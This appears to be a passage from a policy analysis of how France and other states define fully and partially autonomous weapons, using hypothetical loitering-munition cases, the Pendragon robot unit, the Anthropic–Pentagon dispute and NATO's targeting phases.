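A weapon that learns in flight is the most likely real candidate for the forbidden class, and the opinion treats it in two incompatible ways. The CICDE's definitions, which the committee reprinted in an appendix, count unsupervised learning by the machine as self-modification, a mark of full autonomy. In the body of the opinion, however, the committee accepted that weapons in the permitted, partially autonomous class (PALWS in English) may carry learning software "capable of changing their own or another PALWS' rules during a mission", adding that the chain of command still prevails. Such a weapon stays out of the forbidden class only because of the phrase "beyond a determined framework" in that class's definition.

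Under Guideline G9, the ministry sets the conditions for such learning. Jeangène Vilmer gives a stricter version, which requires human involvement whenever what a weapon learns on a mission is used to program new tasks. Even this version doesn't cover the hardest case, in which learning changes what a weapon attacks without giving it a new task.

The munition in case B is sent to attack one model of tank. It could harmlessly adjust its circling after learning that the wind is stronger than forecast. But if it learned that fuel trucks tend to travel with the tanks and started attacking the trucks, it would plainly have left its framework, because the trucks are a new class of target.

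Now suppose the munition's software scores each object from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to the tank, and the munition attacks anything that scores above 0.9. Over the valley it detects several tanks under camouflage netting that score only 0.8, and the software adapts so that netted vehicles score higher. A tractor under a net, which would have scored 0.7 that morning, may now score 0.92. The set of objects that the munition will attack has grown, even though the commander's framework still specifies the same tank, area and deadline.

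A clock and a position sensor can enforce limits of time and place from outside the learning software. The class of target has no such independent check, because in practice "this model of tank" means whatever the recognition software scores above the threshold. Engineers can keep the target class fixed only by keeping that software unchanged. A consistent reading of the French line would therefore let a weapon learn about weather, routes or jamming during a mission but forbid it to retrain its own target recognition. The committee came close to this when it warned that uncontrolled learning could produce unwanted behaviour outside the intended framework. It also worried that a weapon's abilities could drift away from what commanders intend and what soldiers have trained for, but G9 does not turn either concern into a prohibition.

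### Pendragon and the limits of replanning

Pendragon raises the same problem for a whole unit. The senators describe about twenty machines for the experiment, while the Ministère des Armées' press notice *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* gives an eventual total of 75 drones and ground robots and calls Pendragon the army's first autonomous robotic unit. According to ANKASAM's *France to establish its first combat robot unit by summer 2027*, which relays a report in the magazine Le Point, some of the robots carry machine guns or heat-seeking missiles, and a small group of soldiers coordinates the unit through an AI command system. The army began a new phase of trials at the Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan military academy on 14 January 2026, according to Army Recognition's *French Army tests hydrogen-powered Hermione UGV* (2026).

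To see when one of the software's revised plans amounts to a new mission, imagine that a commander orders the unit to hold a crossroads until noon, to attack armoured vehicles within two kilometres, and not to fire into the village. The software then makes four changes:

1. It moves a robot with a machine gun to the other side of the road.
2. It gives a strike drone a different patch to search, still within two kilometres.
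3. It decides to destroy a bridge that the enemy's tanks will have to cross.
4. It goes on attacking at ten past twelve, because tanks are still coming.

The first change is ordinary replanning. The second gives one drone a new framework, since its area is different, but guideline G8 requires approval only when one machine gives another a mission outside the *initial* framework, and the commander's order covers this mission. Destroying the bridge would serve the aim, and the bridge is within range, but it is outside the order because it is not an armoured vehicle. The attack at ten past twelve is also outside the order. A workable test is whether the new plan could lead to any strike that the order does not allow. If it could, the software has changed its mission and needs a person's approval.

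That test is fairly precise, but it has the odd consequence that a unit with very wide discretion is less likely to cross the French line than one with tight instructions, because a vague order is harder for a machine to break. Suppose the commander had told the unit to stop the enemy from using the road that week by attacking anything of military use in the sector. The bridge would then be a permitted target, and so perhaps would fuel trucks and a repair shop. The same software would make the same decision and stay within its orders. G6 and the law of war put some limits on such orders. But because the forbidden class contains only weapons that can exceed their orders, a commander can keep a weapon out of it by giving orders that are almost impossible to exceed.

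Two official French definitions could also class Pendragon differently because of its tactics. The defence ministry's AI agency told Le Gleut and colleagues that the software will eventually propose tactical options that are new to current doctrine. This is not a problem if officers review each option before a mission. But if the software invents a tactic during a fight and carries it out, it fails the CICDE's definition of a semi-autonomous system, which may not modify its "tactical libraries" without human intervention. It could still meet the ethics committee's definition, because an unfamiliar manoeuvre can respect every limit in the order.

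For now, Pendragon is probably on the permitted side. OECD's *French Army Develops Autonomous AI Combat Robots, Raising Future Risks* (2025), a summary of press reports from November 2025, relays an assurance that only humans will decide to fire Pendragon's weapons. If so, the unit resembles case C, with a person in the loop for each shot and software arranging the situation in which that person approves it. But this is an assurance about use, and under P5 the line cannot rest on proper use alone. The demonstrations listed in the Ministère des Armées notice include automated identification and firing, tested safely in an indoor flight cage, so the function exists in some form. A reviewer applying P5 would ask what physically prevents the planning software from using it.

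That is harder to check because, as Le Gleut and colleagues report, Pendragon started from an operational ambition, with no detailed specification, and left much to experiment. This is a sensible way to explore a new technology, but a certifier needs written limits to test a machine against. The ministry would have to write those limits before it could show that the unit respects them.

### What a narrow ban can achieve

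Jeangène Vilmer himself raised the main objection to the French position, that by defining the forbidden class so narrowly, France might be refusing "something nobody ever wanted" and making the realistic weapons look legitimate by comparison. He called this concern legitimate, but answered that the committee meant to move the debate onto partially autonomous weapons, whose legitimacy depends on whether they meet a list of conditions. Most of the opinion's guidelines concern this permitted class, which supports his answer. But the answer concedes much of the objection, because it means that the ban restricts little and control depends mainly on the conditions. It is also hard to reconcile with P5. He argues that states will add autonomy to weapons gradually, whereas the committee claimed a difference in nature. These claims are compatible only if autonomy rises gradually up to the point where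 a weapon can change its own limits, and that point marks a real break.

A better defence is that a ban can be useful even if nobody yet has the weapon. In 1995 the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol on blinding lasers, before these were standard weapons in any army. It bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision. Armies kept their laser rangefinders and target designators, some of which can also damage eyes, on condition that they take feasible precautions against blinding people. A broader ban on military lasers would almost certainly have failed. The protocol resembles what France wants for autonomous weapons, because it combines a narrow ban based on design with a rule for what remains legal.

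The comparison is weaker in two respects. First, blinding lasers were a real product. A Chinese company was marketing a portable one in 1995, and the United States had been developing lasers that could do the same, so states gave up something that some of them wanted. No army has shown comparable interest in a weapon that ignores its commanders. Second, the protocol banned the harm that people objected to, blindness. The French line bans a weapon's ability to change its orders, but a munition can follow its orders exactly and still kill people nobody has looked at.

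The French distinction has also met opposition. Lecoq (2026), in *Amendement N° AE9*, proposed deleting it from the Assembly's resolution, arguing that it risked causing confusion and did not appear in the Geneva group's draft of 5 June 2026. Nobody moved the amendment in committee, so the deputies never voted on it.

The line is valuable because it protects commanders' authority. A weapon that could extend its own mission might start a battle that its government did not want, or go on fighting after a ceasefire. The rules on distinguishing soldiers from civilians do not address that danger. In case B, the munition has no radio link, so nobody can call it off if a ceasefire begins. Its limits confine the damage to one valley, and the forty-minute time limit is a crude substitute for an order to stop.

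P5 does more to make the definition workable, because it gives engineers something to test. They can check whether the targeting software can overwrite the stored area and deadline, feed a munition false positions in a simulator to see whether it turns back at the boundary, and compare its recognition software before and after a flight. These tests don't prove that a weapon will never fail, but they would give two competent reviewers a fair chance of reaching the same answer about the same munition.

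Under such tests, the forbidden class would also include some plausible weapons: a munition that widens its search beyond anything its commander approved, a drone that retrains its target recognition in flight, and a swarm whose members pass one another new types of target. These are ordinary machines with badly designed limits, unlike Florence Parly's Terminator, and a small company could probably build the munition today. If France means to forbid them, its definition is consistent and its ban rules something out. But France could then no longer assume that forbidden weapons "do not yet exist", because checking would require access to the software of other countries' munitions.

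## Do other states draw the line in the same place?

Few states draw the line where France does. The United States does not ban any weapon for being autonomous. China condemns a class of weapons even narrower than the French one, and the British government declines to define the term. Dutch official advisers and the American AI company Anthropic have used the same terms as France, "partially" and "fully" autonomous, but they might not classify weapons the same way.

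### The United States: a review in place of a ban

Under the Pentagon's revised Directive 3000.09, a weapon's class determines how many senior officials have to approve it. "The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Michael Horowitz, who was then in charge of the Pentagon's policy on emerging capabilities, told reporters when he presented it in January 2023, according to Breaking Defense.

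The Department of Defense classes fire-and-forget missiles, the French senators' main example of partial autonomy, as semi-autonomous, even when they find their target only after launch. Suppose a crew picks out an enemy ship and fires a missile towards where it expects the ship to be. Near the end of its flight, the missile's seeker switches on, searches a patch of sea (the "acquisition basket") and homes in on what it finds there. It may be unable to tell the chosen ship from another of the same size. The missile still counts as semi-autonomous if it relies on tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that only chosen targets are in the patch when the seeker switches on. The department gives no figure for that probability. The munition in case B also searches an area for something that matches a profile, but its area is larger, its search lasts forty minutes and nobody has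 picked out a particular tank.

Under the US directive, the design of a weapon in any class must leave people "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The Department of Defense (2012) used the same phrase in the original directive. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the revision kept the phrase, and called it a centrepiece of the American position at the UN. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the department had missed a chance to clear up the ambiguities of the 2012 text. Just Security recounts that American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right level of judgment changes with the circumstances. France defends "appropriate" control in much the same way. But a requirement for judgment is easier to meet than one for control, because a commander can exercise all of the judgment before launch, for example by thinking hard about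 a valley before releasing a munition that nobody can recall.

Other American requirements are firmer, and one is close to the French framework condition. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time frame and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. A munition that widened its own search area would fail this requirement, and the French policy would forbid it too. Learning in flight would also be hard to reconcile with the American rules. After a weapon's initial operational testing, the department wants further changes to the system tested to make sure that they have not degraded critical safety features, and nobody can run such tests on a munition while it is retraining itself in flight.

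An autonomous weapon also needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and of three again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The reviewers check, among other things, that:

- the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to people and objects that are not targets
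- tests under realistic conditions include what an enemy might do to interfere
- engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour
- lawyers have completed their own review.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. A munition approved for use against tanks in open desert would probably need another approval for use against trucks in a city.

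Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as is the ship-defence gun in case A. So are supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels by attacking equipment, and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Case B fits none of these exemptions, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress has since required the department to report any waiver to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration.

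Just Security infers from the directive that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapon, but notes that the department has never directly said so. It also mentions projects that could eventually produce one, such as Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

A new directive may change some of this. The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 required an update by early September and a review every year after that. It called for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", which was also the French ethics committee's first concern, but it also told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or curtail commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgment. A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI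 and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### Britain: from a very high bar to no definition

Britain's defence ministry used to reserve "autonomous" for machines that could understand what a commander was trying to achieve and choose for themselves among several ways of achieving it. Neither Phalanx nor the munition in case B understands a commander's aims, so both would have counted as merely automated. In April 2018 the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence objected that this definition differed from those of most other governments and limited Britain's part in the international debate. It asked the government to align the definition with theirs, but the government declined.

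The ministry changed its approach in a 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. Britain now opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. The test is now the person's role rather than the machine's understanding, so case B can pass if the limits are tight enough. In practice this is close to the French position, although Britain reached it without dividing weapons into two classes.

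Another Lords committee pressed for a definition in December 2023 and used the French terms, "fully" and "partially" autonomous, in its own report. It called a weapon "fully" autonomous if, once activated, it can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further interaction with an operator. "Partially" autonomous weapons had varying degrees of autonomy in critical functions such as identification, classification, interception and engagement, the same four functions that the French ethics committee lists. The committee had in effect combined an American definition of full autonomy with a French definition of partial autonomy. Case B meets both definitions, because a weapon that carries out the whole attack by itself also has autonomy in all four functions.

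The British government again declined to adopt a definition but continued to say that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. Outsiders cannot check that claim without knowing which weapons the government would count as fully autonomous.

### China: five conditions at once

In a position paper for the Geneva talks in April 2018, China listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

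- It carries enough of a payload to kill.
- No person intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

China said that month that it supported a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, then clarified that the ban should cover their use but not their development. Hepworth and colleagues call China's criteria for these weapons technologically and logically implausible. A weapon must have all five characteristics to qualify, so an army could take almost any weapon out of the class by fitting an off switch. A weapon that attacks regardless of its target is already unlawful, because nobody could use it in a way that distinguishes soldiers from civilians. The last two characteristics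 also fit together badly, since the machine must learn from its surroundings and then ignore them when it attacks.

In 2022 China proposed separating "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones. It defined unacceptable weapons by essentially the same five characteristics as before. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must stay under human control and comply with the law of war, and people must be able to suspend them at any time.

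China's two definitions have the same structure as the French doctrine and leave a similar gap between them. The munition in case B is not unacceptable, because it attacks only one model of tank and does not learn, but it is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it after launch. If China applied its second definition strictly, its permitted weapons would face a tougher condition than French ones, which need an emergency shutdown only "if necessary". However, a diplomatic paper is not an order to the Chinese armed forces, so it is weak evidence of what they build.

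### Germany, the Netherlands, Russia and Israel

German diplomats set perhaps the highest bar for autonomy in April 2018, when they told the Geneva meeting that the ability to learn and develop self-awareness was indispensable to it. No weapon in service has self-awareness, so a ban using that definition would have covered no existing weapons. Germany's coalition agreements of 2018 and 2021 rejected autonomous weapons removed from human control, and Germany has since joined France in supporting the two-tier approach. As Cottier (2023) summarised it for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly in *Émergence des systèmes d’armes létales autonomes (SALA)*, the European version of that approach condemns weapons that work completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. That wording omits the main condition in the French definition, which concerns changing the mission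 framework.

Even the French acronym SALA has no fixed meaning. The ethics committee's opinion uses it only for the forbidden class of fully autonomous weapons. Cottier, a Swiss parliamentarian, used it in the Red Cross's broad sense, for any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. He considered only "fully" autonomous weapons, which do this without any meaningful human control, to be already illegal, and he proposed rules for partially autonomous ones. A French officer and a reader of Cottier's report could therefore both say that they oppose SALA and still disagree about case B.

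The Dutch debate is more careful. In 2015 two official advisory bodies, one on international affairs and one on international law, defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets matching preset criteria after a person has decided to deploy it, when nobody can stop the attack once it has begun. Case B fits this definition almost exactly, but the ship-defence gun falls outside it because its crew can stop it. The advisers argued that people could keep meaningful control of such munitions in a "wider loop", by choosing the targets and the weapon and planning the attack before launch, and did not conclude that the munitions were unacceptable. In a second report, in 2021, the same bodies adopted the words "fully" and "partially" autonomous, and recommended banning fully autonomous weapons and regulating partially autonomous ones. They used human control to separate the two,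 so case B would be regulated rather than banned if planning in the wider loop counts as control.

Russia argues that existing law is sufficient and has opposed a binding treaty. In papers for the Geneva talks, it has described a lethal autonomous weapon as a fully autonomous unmanned device, "other than ordnance", that carries out combat or support missions without any operator involvement. The exception for ordnance suits Russia because it arguably excludes the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia uses against Ukraine. CSIS calls the V2U fully autonomous, though it also writes that nobody has yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a machine that can work out for itself how to achieve a given goal.

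Israel has also resisted new binding rules, and like the United States it prefers the term "human judgment" to "human control". It has published far less than the United States about how it would classify a particular weapon, such as its own radar-hunting Harpy.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

France's terms "fully autonomous" and "partially autonomous" reached a much larger public in February 2026, through a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over a software contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

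In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine as vital to the defence of democracy. He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He wrote that even these might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI models were not reliable enough to power them and proper guardrails did not exist. He said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon with research to make such systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

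Amodei draws the line in a different place from France. In case B, the munition selects and attacks a tank with nobody in the loop. Anthropic would refuse to let Claude do the selecting, but France would call the munition partially autonomous. Their reasons also differ, since Anthropic's objection would weaken as the models improved, whereas the French committee objects to any weapon that escapes command, however reliable it is. Amodei's example of Ukraine was also imprecise. CSIS describes a typical strike there as the work of three to six people, with a commander deciding whether to engage. That fits "partially autonomous" well, but the V2U is also used in Ukraine and fits less well.

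The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in using AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but he still demanded access for all lawful purposes. The two sides differed over what "human involvement" covers, though both seemed to reject weapons that lack it. A commander who sets limits and launches a munition is involved, and Directive 3000.09 lets the department field such a munition once senior officials have approved it. "All lawful purposes" would therefore include some weapons that Anthropic calls fully autonomous. The other issue was who should decide, and the government made clear that a supplier should not limit lawful military use.

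The government then blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk. The dispute was still unresolved in June, when the White House told agencies to make sure no company could disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* connected that instruction directly to the dispute.

### The same two weapons in different capitals

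The table applies each definition to the ship-defence gun and to the munition without a radio link. Several entries are inferences, because few governments have published how they classify a weapon like case B.

| Definition | What the class depends on | Case A: ship-defence gun | Case B: loitering munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Whether the weapon can leave its mission framework | Partially autonomous, permitted | Partially autonomous, permitted |
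| United States, 2023 | Whether an operator selects the target | Autonomous but supervised, exempt from senior review | Autonomous, needs senior review |
| Britain, until about 2022 | Whether the machine understands intent | Automated | Automated |
| Britain, since 2022 | Whether human involvement suits the context | No fixed label, permitted | No fixed label, permitted if limits are tight |
| China, 2022 | Five characteristics, or the ability to suspend the weapon | Acceptable | In neither class |
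| Germany, 2018 | Learning and self-awareness | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Dutch advisers, 2015 | Whether anyone can stop the attack | Not autonomous | Autonomous, permitted with control in the wider loop |
| Russia | Full autonomy in a device that is not a munition | Not autonomous | Not covered |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Whether people are out of the loop entirely | Probably partially autonomous | Fully autonomous, refused |

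The munition is physically the same in every row. The answers vary partly because states differ on when a person has to act. France and Britain accept limits set before launch. The United States looks for an operator who chose the target, and China wants someone to be able to intervene until the end. British officials before 2022 and German diplomats in 2018 asked instead what sort of mind the machine had, a question that does not arise for any weapon in service.

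The differences probably depend more on what a government gives up when it calls a weapon autonomous. In Washington, the label leads to more signatures and tests, so the department can accept a broad definition. The Dutch advisers could also accept one because they did not propose banning everything it covered. France and China attach a prohibition to their narrow classes, and Britain attached a promise never to build such weapons. Russia has renounced nothing, but a narrow definition would limit any treaty that other states negotiated. Anthropic is the exception because it combined a broad class with a refusal, and it lost government business as a result.

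This disagreement doesn't make the French definition incoherent. Two French officers could agree on case B every time, even if an American colleague used another word for it. The disagreement becomes a problem when governments put the words into a common rule, because a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" would forbid different things in different countries.

### Can states differ on labels and agree on conduct?

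In case A, the choice of words hardly matters because armed forces end up behaving alike. The Pentagon calls Phalanx autonomous and others do not, but nobody proposes removing it from ships. Several governments told the UN that certain air-defence and missile-defence systems should not count as lethal autonomous weapons, according to *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a UN summary of states' views. They argued that such systems are defensive, have caused no legal controversy in decades of use and run on deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input.

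States also agree to some extent on limits set before launch. The elements of human control they listed for the UN include the ability to restrict a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its use. French commanders must set most of these limits in the mission framework, American weapons must operate within the limits of time and place their commander sets, and Britain accepts such limits as a form of human involvement. All three countries would probably reject a munition that extended its own search, however they classified it.

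States disagree about whether someone must be able to stop the weapon. The UN list includes the ability to interrupt or deactivate it, and China requires that this be possible at any time. France leaves room for a munition without a communications link. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour, but a munition that nobody can contact would have to detect the fault and shut itself down. A shared vocabulary would not resolve this, because these governments disagree about what a soldier may launch.

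A weapon's label also affects how officers can use it, because it determines whose approval they need. Suppose French and American officers are planning a joint attack with the munition in case B. If the munition has passed its legal review and has the required safeguards, the French commander can assess the valley, set the limits and launch on his own responsibility. The American commander can set the same limits, but without a waiver he may use the munition only if senior officials in Washington approved it before development and again before it entered service.

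## At which point in the targeting cycle is the decision to attack made?

In a NATO air campaign, the decision to attack is made in stages. Staff usually choose a planned target well before an aircraft takes off, lawyers and commanders review it several times, and the pilot who releases the bomb may never see what it hits. This supports the French position, because armed forces already rely heavily on choices made before launch. But France's two classes of weapon do not cover software that proposes targets, which is used early in the process, where it can influence the choice of target more than the weapon does.

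### Who decides what in NATO's six phases

*NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) uses the alliance's doctrine to show where people apply the laws of war. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) adds how the process works in practice. The Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned Ekelhof's research, for which she attended targeting courses and wargames and spoke to more than fifty practitioners. Both papers describe six phases of targeting, which overlap in practice. They rely on editions of the doctrine that NATO has since replaced with *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021).

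Before the first phase begins, the North Atlantic Council, the political body where the member states sit, decides to intervene, sets the goals and approves broad "target sets", such as air defences or military supplies. A joint force commander then runs the campaign and needs the Council's approval to attack anything outside those sets.

In phase 1 the commander turns the political goals into military tasks. If the goal is to halt an invading army, one task might be to cut off its fuel. Every later target should serve one of these tasks, but busy staff can slip into "blind target servicing", according to an American air force manual quoted by Ekelhof. Software has a modest role in this phase. The French ethics committee's 2025 opinion on military AI mentions programs that could help staff choose a plan by simulating how the enemy might respond.

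People select most planned targets in phase 2, target development. Analysts study a whole system, such as the enemy's fuel supply, and look for the points where damage would matter most. This can take months. Ekelhof gives the example of an oil refinery, where a strike on the wrong part could start a huge fire and ruin a plant that the country will need after the war. Other staff then check that the intelligence is correct and that the target fits the commander's aims and the law. They also consider what would happen if they left the target alone. A board of legal, political and military advisers presents the results to the commander, who approves, rejects or suspends each target.

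Intelligence officers do most of this work. A Pentagon specialist told Ekelhof that they do 85 to 90 per cent of all targeting. They have far more material than they can examine, which is why armies want software for this phase in particular. When the Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to recognise objects in drone video, analysts were spending 80 per cent of their time on chores such as counting things and typing the results into spreadsheets. They could process only 10 to 15 per cent of the footage.

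In phase 3, specialists match each target with a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. They have used computers for this for years. The Capability Analysis Tool estimates how well a weapon would work against a target, and a program called DCiDE estimates collateral damage. The commander still has to judge whether that damage would be excessive.

Phase 4 is the commander's formal decision. The commander gives final approval to the targets, assigns them to air, land, naval or special forces, and passes on any restrictions, which can be looser for a unit the commander trusts. The French mission framework resembles the orders a unit receives at this point.

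The unit plans and carries out the attack in phase 5. It repeats the earlier steps in finer detail, considering, for example, the daily routines of nearby civilians and the direction from which to strike. Most of the debate on autonomous weapons is about this phase, the first in which anyone uses a weapon. The software used in this phase includes navigation, guidance and, in case B, target recognition.

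In phase 6 staff assess whether the attack worked and whether it was lawful. Software that recognises wrecked aircraft in satellite pictures could help, but some effects are very hard to measure. Ekelhof gives the example of an airfield attack meant partly to make a regime look unable to protect its people.

### When the target will not wait

Some targets appear too late for this process. Roorda distinguishes a vehicle that staff have already examined, at a known location, from vehicles that merely belong to an approved type. When forces find a vehicle of an approved type that nobody has examined, they collect more information and seek approval to attack it. They use a faster sequence within phase 5, known as find, fix, track, target, engage, assess:

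1. **Find:** an analyst, a patrol or a sensor detects a possible target. One American intelligence project taught software what mobile missile launchers normally look like, so that it could alert analysts when a launcher moved into a threatening posture.
2. **Fix:** operators identify the object and its position. In some French armoured vehicles, software called DeMAIA draws a red rectangle around people or equipment up to three kilometres away, but the crew has to work out what they are.
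3. **Track:** operators keep watching the object, often with a camera that follows it automatically.
4. **Target:** staff check the law, the rules of engagement and the risk to civilians, and choose a weapon. An officer with the necessary authority approves the attack, and a greater risk to civilians can mean that a more senior officer has to do so.
5. **Engage:** a crew or operator attacks.
6. **Assess:** they report what they hit, as far as they can tell.

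Ekelhof found that pilots on such missions sometimes receive so few details that they do not know what type of target they are attacking.

Her analysis leaves out weapons used in self-defence, such as the ship's gun in case A, because a crew under attack has no time for an elaborate targeting process. For that gun, the human decisions are mostly which criteria to preset, whether to switch it to automatic mode and whether the crew should stop it.

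### A planned strike with a pilot who sees nothing

Ekelhof followed a routine strike through this sequence in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an ICRC blog post that does not necessarily represent the organization's views. An F-16 pilot has orders to destroy a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain, with bombs that steer themselves to GPS coordinates.

Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the exact points to hit, an estimate of collateral damage and a recommended set of weapons. "Find" means flying to the right area. "Fix" would normally mean confirming the target by sight, but the pilot cannot see it and relies on the aircraft's systems and the earlier checks. Tracking is trivial because the compound does not move. Legal analysis is part of the "target" step, but staff have already done it, and because the risk to civilians is low, the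 pilot may not need to ask for approval in flight. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the pilot presses the switch. During the flight, the pilot gathers no intelligence about the target and does no legal analysis.

By the usual definition, there is a person in the loop. But the campaign group Article 36, quoted in the ICRC post, argues that pressing a fire button when a computer indicates, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not human control in any substantive sense. Ekelhof thinks it is a mistake to ask only about the pilot, because control is distributed among everyone who set the aims, developed the target, estimated the damage and approved the strike. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she concludes that "meaningful human control" is neither the only nor the best way to describe what people do. In *The Human Element In Decisions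 About The Use Of Force* (2020), Ekelhof and Persi Paoli turned the idea into a chart for the UN's disarmament research institute, showing decisions at the strategic, operational and tactical levels and the legal points to consider at each.

### The loitering munition in the same phases

If an attack isn't called uncontrolled just because the pilot never sees the target, perhaps the munition in case B is no less controlled. The table compares the two attacks, assuming that a NATO staff planned both.

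| Stage | Air strike on a compound | Munition sent after one model of tank |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | The commander wants the compound out of action | The commander wants to stop armour in a valley |
| Target development | Staff examine this compound and the commander approves it | Staff approve a class of tank but examine no particular tank |
| Choice of means | Specialists estimate the harm at one known place | They estimate the harm anywhere in ten square kilometres |
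| Commander's decision | One target | A class of target, an area and forty minutes |
| Find, fix, track | The pilot flies to the coordinates | The munition searches and compares objects with a profile |
| Target, engage | The pilot releases the bomb | The munition dives on a match |
| Last chance for a person to prevent the strike | Release of the bomb | Launch of the munition |

Roorda calls the moment in the last row the point of "no return", after which nobody can influence the direct violent effects. A sniper reaches it when pulling the trigger. For a cruise missile that its crew can reprogram in flight, it comes some time after launch. For a platform programmed to find and attack enemy tanks in a certain area, which is almost identical to case B, Roorda puts the point at launch.

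The person who launches an autonomous munition must be satisfied that the expected results will be lawful. According to Roorda, this depends on knowing five things: the present situation, how the weapon behaves, how the situation could change before it strikes, how reliable the intelligence is, and what the law and the orders require. A commander who has doubts can limit the weapon to a smaller area or a shorter time, pick targets that look nothing like civilian vehicles, or cancel the attack. The law of war regulates the attack and does not require the munition to understand proportionality.

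This is a good answer to people who say that an autonomous weapon must be able to reason like a lawyer. A commander can decide before launch that enemy tanks are lawful targets, that no civilians appear to be in the valley, and that even the worst strike likely to occur there would not cause excessive harm. Other judgements depend on facts that do not yet exist:

- **Surrender:** the crew of a particular tank may be trying to give up when the munition finds it.
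- **The choice between targets:** if attacks on several targets would bring a similar advantage, Additional Protocol I requires attackers to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. Suppose one tank is in an open field and another is beside a farmhouse. A munition that attacks the first match will make no such choice.
- **Cancellation:** attackers must call off an attack if it turns out to be unlawful, but nobody can contact this munition.

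Civilians can also move a long way in forty minutes. If the search area is a square, each side is about 3.2 kilometres long. A family just outside it at launch, walking at five kilometres an hour, could cross the whole area before the munition's time runs out. The commander's information about where civilians are could therefore be badly out of date, even though it was accurate at launch.

Defenders of case B can reply that the law requires only feasible precautions, and that nobody can recall an ordinary bomb either. But an ordinary bomb falls for about a minute towards a place that staff have studied. A commander who chooses a munition without a radio link has also helped make cancellation impossible, and should have a reason for choosing it over one that somebody could recall.

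Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) raises a concern about attacks like this, in which the planners do not specify when and where force will be applied. Roorda's account of NATO practice partly supports this concern. When forces come across a vehicle that merely belongs to an approved type, someone normally gathers more information about it and approval is given for the attack. The munition skips both steps and attacks once it matches the vehicle to the type. It carries out a human decision about a type of tank, but NATO would usually require another decision about the particular tank.

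How much the lack of an extra human decision matters depends on where the weapon is used. Such a decision might add almost nothing in an empty desert, but in a valley with a road it would give somebody a chance to notice a family.

### When software develops the target

Case C has the opposite problem, because people approve the target at every formal stage but may not have really chosen it. Ekelhof warned about this in 2018. Software can determine which data reach analysts and attach labels such as "combatant" or "hostile intent", and more advanced software can propose a particular target. She thought such tools could be at least as influential as automation in the weapon, even though they do not release weapons. Roorda acknowledged in 2015 that his argument would fail if machines took over the whole targeting process, from setting goals to launching weapons, but he considered this unrealistic.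 Armed forces have not automated the whole process, but they have automated much of phase 2.

The ethics committee of the French Ministry of Defence acknowledged that some software can help with identification and classification "intended to give rise to a critical human decision such as engagement". It left these programs out of its 2021 opinion, seeing no benefit in studying them together with autonomous weapons.

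This separation is hard to maintain even under the committee's own definitions. Its definition of a weapon system covers functions from identification to firing, and the parts can include sensors, computers and software joined by data links. The chain in case C, from the drone's camera to the bomb, nearly fits this definition. More importantly, a weapon counts as partially autonomous only if commanders assign its tasks after assessing the situation. If a program has filtered the evidence and ranked the threats, the commanders' assessment depends on the software that the committee left out. The ICRC discusses such software alongside autonomous weapons in its report on the challenges of contemporary conflicts.

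Israel's Lavender is the best-known example. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, the program scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at its peak it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. Staff checked a sample of several hundred and found the program right about 90 per cent of the time. Officers then received broad permission to use its lists. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that it was a man.

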